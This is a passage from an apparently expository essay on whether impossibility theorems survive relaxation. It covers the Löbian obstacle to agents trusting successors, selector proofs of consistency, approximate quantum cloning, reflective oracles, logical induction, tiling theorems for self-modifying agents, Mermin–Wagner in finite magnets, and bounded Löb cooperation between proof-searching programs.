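A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then work through any formal proof and show that each line is assertible. It therefore proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible.

Löb's theorem still applies to provability in this system, so the system cannot prove □φ → φ in general. Instead, it proves "if □φ, then φ is assertible". Repeating Löb's proof with "assertible" in place of "provable" fails at step 4, which needs the implication from "φ is assertible" to φ that the system lacks.

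To use the weaker conclusion, Weaver changes the rule for action so that whenever φ would permit an action, "φ is assertible" also permits it. The agent that found φ in its notebook can now act on it without repeating the proof. It can also rely on an assistant that reports having proved φ, or act on a short argument that a proof exists when the proof would be too long to write down.

This works well if the original arithmetic is sound. Weaver proves that the system then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible. But the new rule makes a false axiom more harmful. Suppose the agent starts from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". The enlarged system is still consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that every sentence is, so the agent may take any action. Without Weaver's rule, the agent would hold some false beliefs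 about arithmetic but would not automatically have permission for every action.

Approving a successor that acts by itself is harder. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to use the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems. His other solution weakens the standard for action. The first agent has to prove "it is assertible that the action achieves the goal", with "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times, rather than prove that the action achieves the goal. Its successor has to prove the same statement with κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent can prove that the successor acts only when it has proved the statement with κ₂ repetitions. Whatever is provable is assertible, which adds one repetition, so the successor's action also meets the first agent's standard.

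The next successor uses κ₃ repetitions, where κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and the series continues forever. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, but any finite set of these equations has a solution, so adding all of them to a consistent theory does not create a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large unspecified number and calls the system "admittedly nonstandard".

The construction gives an endless series of agents that share one system, which the Löbian obstacle seemed to rule out. But Weaver assumes without proof that his earlier results carry over to the system with these equations. The agents also never establish that the goal will be achieved, only that this is assertible some indefinite number of times over. Weaver does not discuss whether they would put off the goal forever, as in the procrastination paradox.

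### Consistency as a scheme

The logician Sergei Artemov makes the most ambitious claim. Gödel's second theorem concerns one sentence, "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov replaces that sentence with an infinite series of sentences, or scheme: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. He argues that the scheme is closer to what David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, had in mind. Hilbert's method was to take any given derivation and show that it did not lead to a contradiction.

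The scheme and the single sentence are equivalent over the ordinary numbers, but PA cannot derive the sentence from the scheme. The axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these structures an infinite number satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1. Such a number does not correspond to any proof that a person or machine could write. Artemov therefore considers it a fallacy to infer from PA's inability to prove the single sentence that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

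To prove the whole scheme at once, he uses what he calls a selector proof:

1. Take any derivation in PA. It is finite, so it uses only finitely many of PA's infinitely many axioms.
2. PA can prove that any finite set of its axioms is consistent. This is a standard result.
3. PA can therefore prove that this particular derivation does not end in 0 = 1. A simple program, the selector, writes out the proof.
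4. PA also proves that the selector succeeds for every derivation.

Artemov changes which claim counts as consistency. Every step in Gödel's and Löb's proofs still holds, and Artemov does not claim otherwise. PA still cannot prove the single consistency sentence, and selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

Grobner shows that the same method works for ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and agrees that it reveals something between checking derivations one at a time and proving the single consistency sentence. But he also describes a selector that is almost worthless. It checks whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If the number does not, the selector turns the check into a proof that it does not. If the number does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector uses the contradiction to derive the same statement, even though it is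 false. PA can also verify that this selector always succeeds.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) excludes such selectors by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind each one. He replies to critics that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, because logicians must reject contrived consistency sentences such as Rosser's. This is a fair reply in a debate about what consistency means, but it does not help an agent that acts only on formal proofs, because either selector lets the agent draw the same general conclusion that each number provably fails to code a proof of 0 = 1.

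Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on what consistency means, but he discusses a result that he credits to the logician Aleksandar Ignjatović. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T can prove "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This is trivial when W is T itself, so every theory has a selector proof of its own consistency, although some selectors that the result supplies would not meet Artemov's requirement for a genuine argument. But PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, so an agent reasoning in PA cannot use the method to prove the consistency of a successor's axioms if the successor adds this one.

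Suppose the agent at the dam uses Artemov's selector. The successor will close the gate only if it finds a proof that closing it is safe, and such a proof would make T inconsistent. For each candidate x, the agent can show that T proves x is not such a proof. To conclude that no such proof exists, it would have to go from "for every x, T proves that x is not such a proof" to "for every x, x is not such a proof". That step requires trusting that what T proves is true, and the agent lacked that trust to begin with. Weaver had already shown in 2013 that no consistent theory of the usual kind that includes PA always allows this step. Weaver's own rule would let the agent act anyway, but the permission would then come from the rule rather than from the selector.

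Artemov compares his result to the discovery of the faulty premise in von Neumann's proof against hidden variables, and says his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI. The comparison works as a reply to the popular claim that no system can prove anything worth calling its own consistency. It works less well for agents, because Bohm's theory did what people thought von Neumann had ruled out, whereas selector proofs leave the agent at the dam unable to approve its successor. The agent could check any proof the successor actually produced, but it wouldn't need a selector to do so.

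Anyone who relies on an impossibility theorem should ask what mathematical structure the theorem uses to represent the system, and whether another structure would represent it equally well while allowing what the theorem rules out.

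## Whether the theorem survives approximation

Many impossibility theorems rule out something exact, such as a proof, a certainty or a gate that never errs. People who build things seldom need exactness, so it matters what the same mathematics allows if they accept a small error. Physicists have answered this question almost completely for a theorem about copying quantum states.

### Copying a quantum state

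The simplest quantum systems have two levels. An electron, for example, can have spin up, written |0⟩, or spin down, written |1⟩, along a given direction. It can also be in a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, in which case a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a machine's output for a combination of two states is the same combination of its outputs for each state.

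Suppose a machine could copy any state onto a blank particle. It would turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Now feed it the equal combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. By linearity, the output is

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

But two real copies of the input would be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

When both particles are measured, two real copies disagree half the time, whereas the machine's outputs always agree. So a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly must fail on the combination. This is the no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published in 1982 and Dennis Dieks found independently that year. It applies only to unknown states, since someone who knows the state can prepare as many copies as they like.

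The proof leaves open how good an imperfect copy can be. Physicists measure this by fidelity, the probability that a copy passes a test for being in the original state. A random particle has a fidelity of 1/2. Keeping the original and handing over a random particle as the "copy" gives fidelities of 1 and 1/2, an average of 3/4. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery designed a machine that does better. It has an internal part with two states of its own, |↑⟩ and |↓⟩, and works as follows:

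|0⟩ becomes √(2/3) |0⟩|0⟩|↑⟩ + √(1/6) (|0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩)|↓⟩

|1⟩ becomes √(2/3) |1⟩|1⟩|↓⟩ + √(1/6) (|0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩)|↑⟩

For the input |0⟩, both copies are right with probability 2/3. With probability 1/3, only one copy is right, and it is equally likely to be either one. The fidelity of each copy is therefore 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The same calculation gives 5/6 for every other input, including the equal combination that the first machine failed to copy. Dagmar Bruß and colleagues proved in 1998 that no machine that copies all states equally well can do better.

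Approximation has turned the ban into a number that experimenters can check. The number also helps detect eavesdroppers when two people exchange particles to agree on a secret key. If an eavesdropper copies each particle with Bužek and Hillery's machine, keeps one copy and sends the other on, about one in six of the receiver's results will be wrong. The two people can discover these errors by comparing a sample of their results.

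An error of one sixth grows when the copies are copied. The fidelity after k generations is (1 + (2/3)ᵏ)/2, which is 72% for the second generation and 51% for the tenth, barely better than a random particle.

### Löb's theorem with degrees of belief

The Löbian obstacle is derived for agents whose beliefs are all-or-nothing. Suppose instead that an agent gives each sentence a probability and accepts the sentences with a probability of at least 99%. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that an agent certain of "if I accept φ, then φ" is also certain of φ. Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2013 post, *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, that this counterpart is false.

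To see why, one needs an agent that has beliefs about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described one in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent gives to φ. The agent's language also has a symbol for P, so the agent can give probabilities to sentences about P. The reflection scheme of Christiano and his co-authors requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

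If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however narrow, but not necessarily of their exact values.

Let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1, to which the agent gives probability 0. By the scheme, the agent is certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 99%. The agent is therefore certain that it does not accept 0 = 1, and so it is certain of "if I accept 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If the counterpart of Löb's theorem were true, the agent would have to be certain that 0 = 1, but it gives that sentence probability 0.

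Löb's proof breaks down at his self-referential sentence ψ. When φ is 0 = 1, ψ is equivalent to "my probability for ψ is below 99%". If P(ψ) were below 99%, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain of ψ, so P(ψ) would be 1. If P(ψ) were above 99%, the agent would be certain that ψ was false, so P(ψ) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(ψ) is exactly 99%. That is high enough for the agent to accept ψ, but it gives only a 1% probability to the sentence "I accept ψ". The counterpart of the first Löb condition therefore fails for acceptance, because the agent can't tell whether its own probability for ψ is below 99%.

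This solves one version of the problem at the dam. The agent has calculated that closing the gate would be a disaster, so it gives "setting 0 is safe" a probability of 0. It is also certain that this probability is below 99%. If an exact copy of the agent closes the gate only when the copy accepts that sentence, the agent can be certain that the copy will leave the gate open. The agent that relied on proofs could not reach this conclusion.

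The scheme has serious drawbacks. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but no algorithm can calculate them if the agent is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA). Someone with such an algorithm could go through all the sentences of arithmetic, each time keeping either the sentence or its negation, whichever was not too improbable given the earlier choices. The result would be a consistent theory that settled every sentence and whose axioms a machine could recognise, which contradicts Gödel's first theorem. The procrastination paradox also reappears. Finally, the scheme covers only the agent's present beliefs, so it gives the agent no reason to trust a successor that has learned more.

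### Reflective oracles

Another approach uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can. Ordinary oracles do not help with self-reference. An oracle can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but not whether every program that consults the oracle halts. That requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limit for programs that consult it.

Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes the same regress in the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that combines the forecasts of a whole class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The best predictor for such a class makes forecasts that are harder to calculate than those of any hypothesis in the class. A stronger oracle makes these forecasts calculable, but it also enlarges the class, and the best predictor for the larger class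 is again harder to calculate than anything in it. The proof-based agent had a similar problem in the other direction, because each successor needed a weaker theory.

A reflective oracle ends the regress by answering some questions at random. Each question is whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, and the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any probability of answering yes.

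A program can query an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the only case where the oracle may answer at random. With such an oracle, Kusum explains, the best predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses that it predicts.

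Reflective oracles also solved a long-standing problem in game theory. A player who learns about opponents by Bayesian reasoning must give some probability to the strategies those opponents actually use. But if the opponents reason in the same way, their best strategies depend on their beliefs about the player. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class, and others later proved several impossibility results. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct such a class, which includes every computable strategy. Bayesian players who use this class and repeat a known game forever eventually come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy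 alone.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on each answer, but nobody running it can tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". It is better than having no algorithm, but of little use to an agent that has to act by a deadline.

The most ambitious recent use is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google. Standard reinforcement learning treats an agent as separate from its environment. The agents in this paper instead predict their own actions along with everything else, so they have to learn about themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact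 copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same, whereas classical game theory recommends defection.

For this to work, each agent's hypotheses must include worlds containing agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that includes such worlds and still covers every computable world. They present the resulting agents as an ideal, though they think these agents resemble current AI systems built on models that predict both observations and actions.

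However, the Löbian obstacle concerns trust in a successor whose actions the agent cannot foresee. By the Vingean principle, an agent should be capable of such trust. An agent with a reflective oracle never needs it, because it can look up how likely its successor is to do anything, no matter how clever the successor is.

### Trusting later beliefs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, comes closer. *Math for AI safety* describes it as a market in which each arithmetical sentence is a stock, and a sentence's price on a given day is the agent's probability that it is true. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems day by day. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

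A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. For example, the price of a share in "the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is 7" should settle near 0.1 long before anyone calculates the digit, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on many such sentences.

The market's prices also have a self-trust property. Conditional on the price of φ being above 0.9 on some later day, today's price for φ is at least about 0.9. If this conditional price were regularly lower, a trader could profit by buying now, on condition that the later price is high, and then selling at the later price. Nobody has to work out the later price in advance, so an agent with such beliefs can defer to a better-informed version of itself without predicting that version's conclusions, as the Vingean principle requires.

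The result is approximate in two ways. It holds only in the long run, with an error that shrinks over time but has no guaranteed bound on any particular day. It also blurs the threshold, so a later price just above 0.9 counts only partly as "above 0.9". With a sharp threshold, a sentence like "my later price will be below 0.9" would bring back the usual contradiction.

Part of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem survives as well. If PA is consistent and the market receives only PA's theorems, the price of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The agent can be fairly confident that its axioms are consistent but never becomes certain. This uncertainty is much less of an obstacle for an agent that acts on probabilities than the lack of a proof is for an agent that acts only on proofs.

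A logical inductor's prices are computable, unlike the probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors. The published algorithm is far too slow to use, because it tracks a growing list of possible traders and searches by brute force for prices that none of them can exploit. Demski and colleagues point out that its early prices can also be almost anything.

### What it means for an agent to tile

Logical induction deals with beliefs, but an agent that approves or rejects successors also makes decisions. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, a set of properties tiles if the agent never prefers to modify its later self in ways that would violate those properties.

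Many decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so most decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows such a theory would want to rewrite itself before the toss, so its way of making decisions does not tile.

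Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it pays the $10. In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent considers its response to each observation separately, while in UDT 1.1 it chooses its responses to all possible observations together.

UDT 1.1 has a simple tiling theorem. Its one assumption, Policy Fairness, is that the value of a set of responses depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is a plan without it that produces the same behaviour and is therefore equally good. Demski and colleagues consider the theorem unsatisfying because the agent has made every decision in advance, so no later decision is left for it to trust.

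UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that it presses green on the other occasion, red looks better each time. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green. A second theorem therefore assumes that whenever an overall plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that plan also looks at least as good by itself. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good.

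### The assumptions of the third theorem

Their third theorem tries to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. Imagine a new agent at the dam that uses UDT 1.0. Today it can rewrite its code so that it will choose setting 60 in tomorrow's flood, or it can leave its code alone and decide tomorrow. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification. The agent can fix tomorrow's setting, but it cannot start a chain of rewrites.

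2. **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Rewriting the code to choose 60 is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it and then choosing 60 anyway. The world responds to what the agent does, and the way the agent reached its decision makes no difference.

3. **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider every pair made up of an action today and a setting tomorrow. Suppose the agent learns only that tomorrow's setting will be the one from the best pair. With its best action today, it must then expect a result at least as good as the best pair really offers, by its own standards. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)

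4. **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the setting that looks best tomorrow by itself is also the one from the best pair. This rules out problems like the red and green buttons.

5. **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose tomorrow's setting by the rule of UDT 1.0. It does not have to know which setting the rule will select.

The proof compares the rewrite with the agent's best alternative:

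- By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then choosing 60.
- That combination is one of the pairs, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
- By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least the value of the best pair if it takes its best action today and tomorrow's setting comes from the best pair.
- By Action Coordination, "the setting from the best pair" can be replaced with "the setting that looks best by itself".
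- By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will choose that setting, so this information adds nothing.

The best action that leaves the code unchanged is therefore worth at least as much as the rewrite. The same argument applies to every permitted self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers one, though it may be indifferent.

This is progress because the agent can approve its later self based on what it knows about the later self's method, without knowing what the later self will do. But Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches, and the proof requires the agent to reason about its own expectations. Christiano's probabilistic system could make that reasoning consistent, but the system is uncomputable.

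### Why Faith in Joint Argmax is so strong

An agent can reasonably believe that searching for the best setting tends to find a good one, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires more. Suppose a full calculation would show that the best setting for tomorrow is 43, with a value of 95. So far the agent has evaluated only setting 60, which is worth 93. If it learns that tomorrow it will choose whichever setting the full calculation shows is best, it might cautiously expect a value of 90. It would then mistakenly prefer to rewrite itself today to choose 60.

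The assumption rules out such caution. The agent must expect at least 95, even though it has not done the calculation that would give 95. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent has to value its later choice as accurately as if it had foreseen it.

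The assumption allows the agent to expect too much from its later decisions. An agent that always expected 100 from them would satisfy the assumption, however badly they turned out. The theorem therefore shows when an agent will choose not to modify itself, but not whether that choice is right.

A small error in Faith in Joint Argmax has a limited effect, because the proof uses the assumption only once and the later steps do not enlarge the error. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it will never prefer a self-modification by more than ε. In the example, it undervalues its future choice by 5 and prefers the rewrite by 3. An agent that assigns even a small penalty to rewriting itself would not act on a preference smaller than that penalty.

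It is harder to say whether a realistic agent's error would be small. An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that the average error falls to zero for an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results. The proof has no known author or independent checks, so it deserves little weight. Even if it is correct, a low average error doesn't rule out rare disasters. An agent that makes a serious mistake in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making them, yet its average error approaches zero. One bad rewrite could also be permanent. Demski and colleagues make the related point that a learning agent can never observe all the consequences of a change that affects it forever.

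Demski's later work relaxes a different part of the theorem. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions with certain effects. In the second, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is more realistic for a machine on physical hardware. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) credits Garrabrant with the idea of having instances of the agent communicate.

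Connecting the theorems to logical induction has proved difficult. At any time, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor assigns it no probability. UDT needs probabilities for such sentences because the agent's beliefs are part of the situation it responds to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification to supply them, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that this and some further conditions will lead to a good tiling theorem. UDT also needs a prior, the probabilities the agent starts with, and a logical inductor's early beliefs are a poor choice. In *coherent care*, a post from early 2026, Demski described the need to supply a prior as a real drawback of the theory and was still looking for an achievable next theorem.

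### How errors add up

Allowing some error has very different effects on different theorems. The automatic gate of Moser and colleagues remains impossible even if it may sometimes err. Quantum copying still has a fixed gap of one sixth that no method can close. For Löb's theorem, any margin of error above zero avoids the contradiction, and the remaining difficulty is finding an agent that can calculate its own probabilities in a reasonable time.

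An error small enough to accept in one step can add up to an unacceptable one over many steps. Suppose each new version of an AI system has a 99% chance of keeping some safety property, provided the previous version had it. After 100 versions, the chance that the property has survived is about 37%. If the developers instead halved the risk of losing the property with each version, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk would stay below 2% however many versions they built. But they would need stronger evidence about each version than about the one before, even as the versions became harder to understand.

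When a theorem shows that something cannot be done exactly, one should ask whether allowing a small error removes the impossibility or only weakens it. One should also ask whether that error stays small when the system repeats the step many times.

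## Whether the theorem survives finite resources

Some impossibility theorems assume something infinite, such as an endless series of successors or proofs of unlimited length. Some of these theorems don't constrain real systems, which are finite, but for others a longer proof gives the same conclusion about finite systems.

### The Mermin–Wagner theorem

Each atom in a magnetic material has a spin that behaves like a small compass needle. In the simplest magnets, neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so at absolute zero they all line up. The Mermin–Wagner theorem, published in 1966, applies to an infinite layer one atom thick in which spins affect only nearby spins and no direction is special. At any temperature above absolute zero, such a layer has no long-range order, which means that the directions of two spins become unrelated as the distance between them grows.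 Halperin (2018), in *On the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem and its limitations*, recounts that Pierre Hohenberg first proved a result of this kind for superfluids and superconductors, and that David Mermin and Herbert Wagner immediately extended it to magnets.

Heat disturbs the alignment through waves in which the spins' direction turns gradually from place to place. Since no direction is special, turning all the spins together takes no energy, and a wave that spreads the turn over a long distance takes very little. In a layer, waves between one and two micrometres long cause as much disorder as waves between one and two metres long. Every doubling of the layer's width therefore adds the same amount of disorder, so the total grows as the logarithm of the width. *Lectures on ultrathin film ferromagnetism* (2026) explains that the total becomes infinite only as the sample's volume does.

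In *Physical limitations of the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem*, Palle and Sunko (2021) worked out what the theorem implies for finite samples. They kept the original argument but left out waves longer than the sample, which gives an upper limit on the magnetisation instead of a proof that it is zero. When the thermal energy equals the coupling between spins, their formula limits a visible layer of about 10¹⁶ atoms to roughly 24% of full magnetisation. Halving that limit would take a layer of more than 10⁶² atoms.

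Finite size preserves much less magnetic order in a chain of atoms, because the disorder grows in proportion to the chain's length. The formula for chains limits one of about 10⁸ atoms to 3.5% of full magnetisation, and one 64 times as long to half that. Finite size has an even stronger effect in superconductors than in magnetic layers. Palle and Sunko calculate that a single superconducting layer would have to be about 10³³ metres wide, far wider than the observable universe, before the theorem ruled out superconductivity at 100 K.

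### Simulations of finite magnets

An upper limit on magnetisation does not show that a finite layer is magnetised. In *Breaking through the Mermin-Wagner limit in 2D van der Waals magnets*, Jenkins, Rózsa and colleagues (2022) used simulations to test whether it is. They modelled square flakes 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 nanometres wide, in which the spins had no preferred direction. The largest flake had 8 million atoms. They varied the temperature from 0 to 90 K in steps of 2.5 K. At each temperature, they ran 40 million steps of random changes to the spins and measured only during the last million, after the flake had settled.

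The largest flake was magnetised at low temperatures and lost its magnetisation at about 23 K. This temperature falls slowly as flakes get bigger. The formula that Jenkins and colleagues fitted to their results gives 29 K for a flake 50 nanometres wide, 14 K for one a centimetre wide, and about 4 K for one 10²⁵ metres wide, approaching the size of the observable universe. (One passage in the paper has the temperature falling below 1 K somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ metres, which contradicts this formula.) Earlier theoretical work independently supports this extrapolation, which would otherwise be reckless because it rests on four flakes no more than a micrometre wide. That work showed that the distance over which spins stay aligned grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

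The simulations do not contradict the theorem. A finite flake is magnetised because its spins stay aligned over distances greater than its width, whereas long-range order requires alignment over any distance. Jenkins and colleagues also measured the strength of the magnetisation regardless of its direction. The direction drifts, especially in small flakes, so the magnetisation averages to zero over a long enough time. At 10 K the direction stayed within 5 degrees of its average, but that simulation covered only 40 billionths of a second. Storing data in such a flake would require something else to hold the direction steady, such as a magnetic material underneath.

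Laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. Single layers of chromium triiodide do stay magnetised, but *Nanoelectronics with Two-Dimensional Magnets*, a 2026 review, attributes this to anisotropy: the crystal favours some directions over others, which violates a different premise of the theorem. In the simulations, anisotropy raised the crossover temperature of the largest flake only from 23 K to 27 K. Palle and Sunko add that impurities or a weak link to a neighbouring layer can have the same effect as finite size, so the reason a magnet stays magnetised despite the theorem varies from sample to sample.

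### A finite chain of successors

The Löbian obstacle stops an agent from approving a successor that uses the same theory, but each successor can use a weaker theory than its predecessor. If the agent needs only N successors, it can start with a theory that its designers have strengthened N times.

Suppose the agent at the dam needs three. Let PA₁ be Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the soundness schema for PA, which says of every sentence that if PA proves it, it is true. Let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the soundness schema for PA₁, and let PA₃ be PA₂ plus the soundness schema for PA₂. The agents then use these theories:

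| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Theory it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | PA₃ | PA₂ |
| Successor 1 | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| Successor 2 | PA₁ | PA |
| Successor 3 | PA | only theories weaker than PA |

The original agent has to rule out that successor 1 will close the gate. It has calculated that closing the gate is unsafe, and it has the axiom "if PA₂ proves that closing the gate is safe, then closing the gate is safe". It concludes that PA₂ does not prove that closing the gate is safe, so successor 1 will never find such a proof. The original agent doesn't have to examine successors 2 and 3, because successor 1 takes any action, including building successor 2, only after proving in PA₂ that the action meets the goal, and the original agent trusts what PA₂ proves.

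Successor 3 can still operate the dam, but it cannot approve another agent that reasons in PA. It also cannot approve leaving its own code unchanged, since that counts as choosing an identical successor. It could hand over to an agent with a theory weaker than PA, which would lengthen the chain without making it endless. Otherwise it must take its default action and open the gate fully.

If nobody knows how many successors the agent will need, the designers can overestimate. The number 10¹⁰⁰ is short to write down, and if PA is sound, so is the theory that results from strengthening it 10¹⁰⁰ times. At a billion decisions a second, such a chain would last more than 10⁸⁰ years. The designers can even let the agent choose the number by giving it a theory that contains PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and all the rest, any one of which it can pick for its first successor. That choice fixes the number of remaining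 steps. Running out of theories is therefore a much smaller problem in practice than it seems.

The descent has other drawbacks. Successor 1 cannot rely on a recorded claim that the original agent proved something in PA₃, because PA₂ does not prove that PA₃ is sound. No successor can adopt stronger mathematics than its predecessor had. A long chain also brings back a version of the procrastination paradox. Every agent above the bottom of the chain can prove that the next one will ensure the button gets pressed, so with 10¹⁰⁰ theories the button may stay unpressed for 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A finite chain does not tile, because each agent reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, but it may be enough for a particular machine.

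### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that a version of Löb's theorem applies to real programs, which can search only for proofs of limited length. The original theorem concerns proofs of any length.

Critch measures the length of a proof in characters, as one would measure a text file. He considers a family of sentences, p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on, and a limit f(k) on the length of proofs of p(k). His theorem is that if a theory T proves

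"for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true",

then there is some threshold such that T also proves

"for every k above the threshold, p(k) is true".

The theorem depends on four assumptions about lengths and notation:

- T can describe every computable function, as PA can.
- T can write a number using about as many symbols as the number has binary digits. The traditional notation of PA uses about a million symbols for the number one million, whereas binary uses 20.
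- Proofs may define abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear in full only once.
- The limit f(k) is generous enough to cover the cost of checking proofs. If a sentence has a proof of n characters, T can prove that this proof exists, using at most E(n) characters for some function E. As k grows, f(k) must outgrow E(n) even when n is a large multiple of the number of binary digits in k.

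The proof follows Löb's own, but with the length of each step counted in characters. The self-referential sentence becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) is well below f(k). Given proofs of "if A, then B" and of A, there is a proof of B whose length is the sum of their lengths plus a constant. Reasoning about a proof of g(k) characters takes up to E(g(k)) more characters. The total length must be at most f(k).

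The proof fits within the limit because T proves the main steps once, for every k at the same time. That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has binary digits, or about 20 for a limit of a million characters. In the Mermin–Wagner theorem, slow logarithmic growth allows finite magnets to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Here it has the opposite effect, because it keeps Löb's argument short enough for a program with limited resources to carry out.

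### Two programs that search for proofs about each other

Critch applied the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. The original FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It may search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

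Suppose two copies of this program play each other. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so it looks as though both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch reports that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In fact both programs cooperate if k is large enough:

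1. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself".
2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. FairBot searches through all proofs of that length, so it finds this one. It then cooperates, which makes p(k) true.
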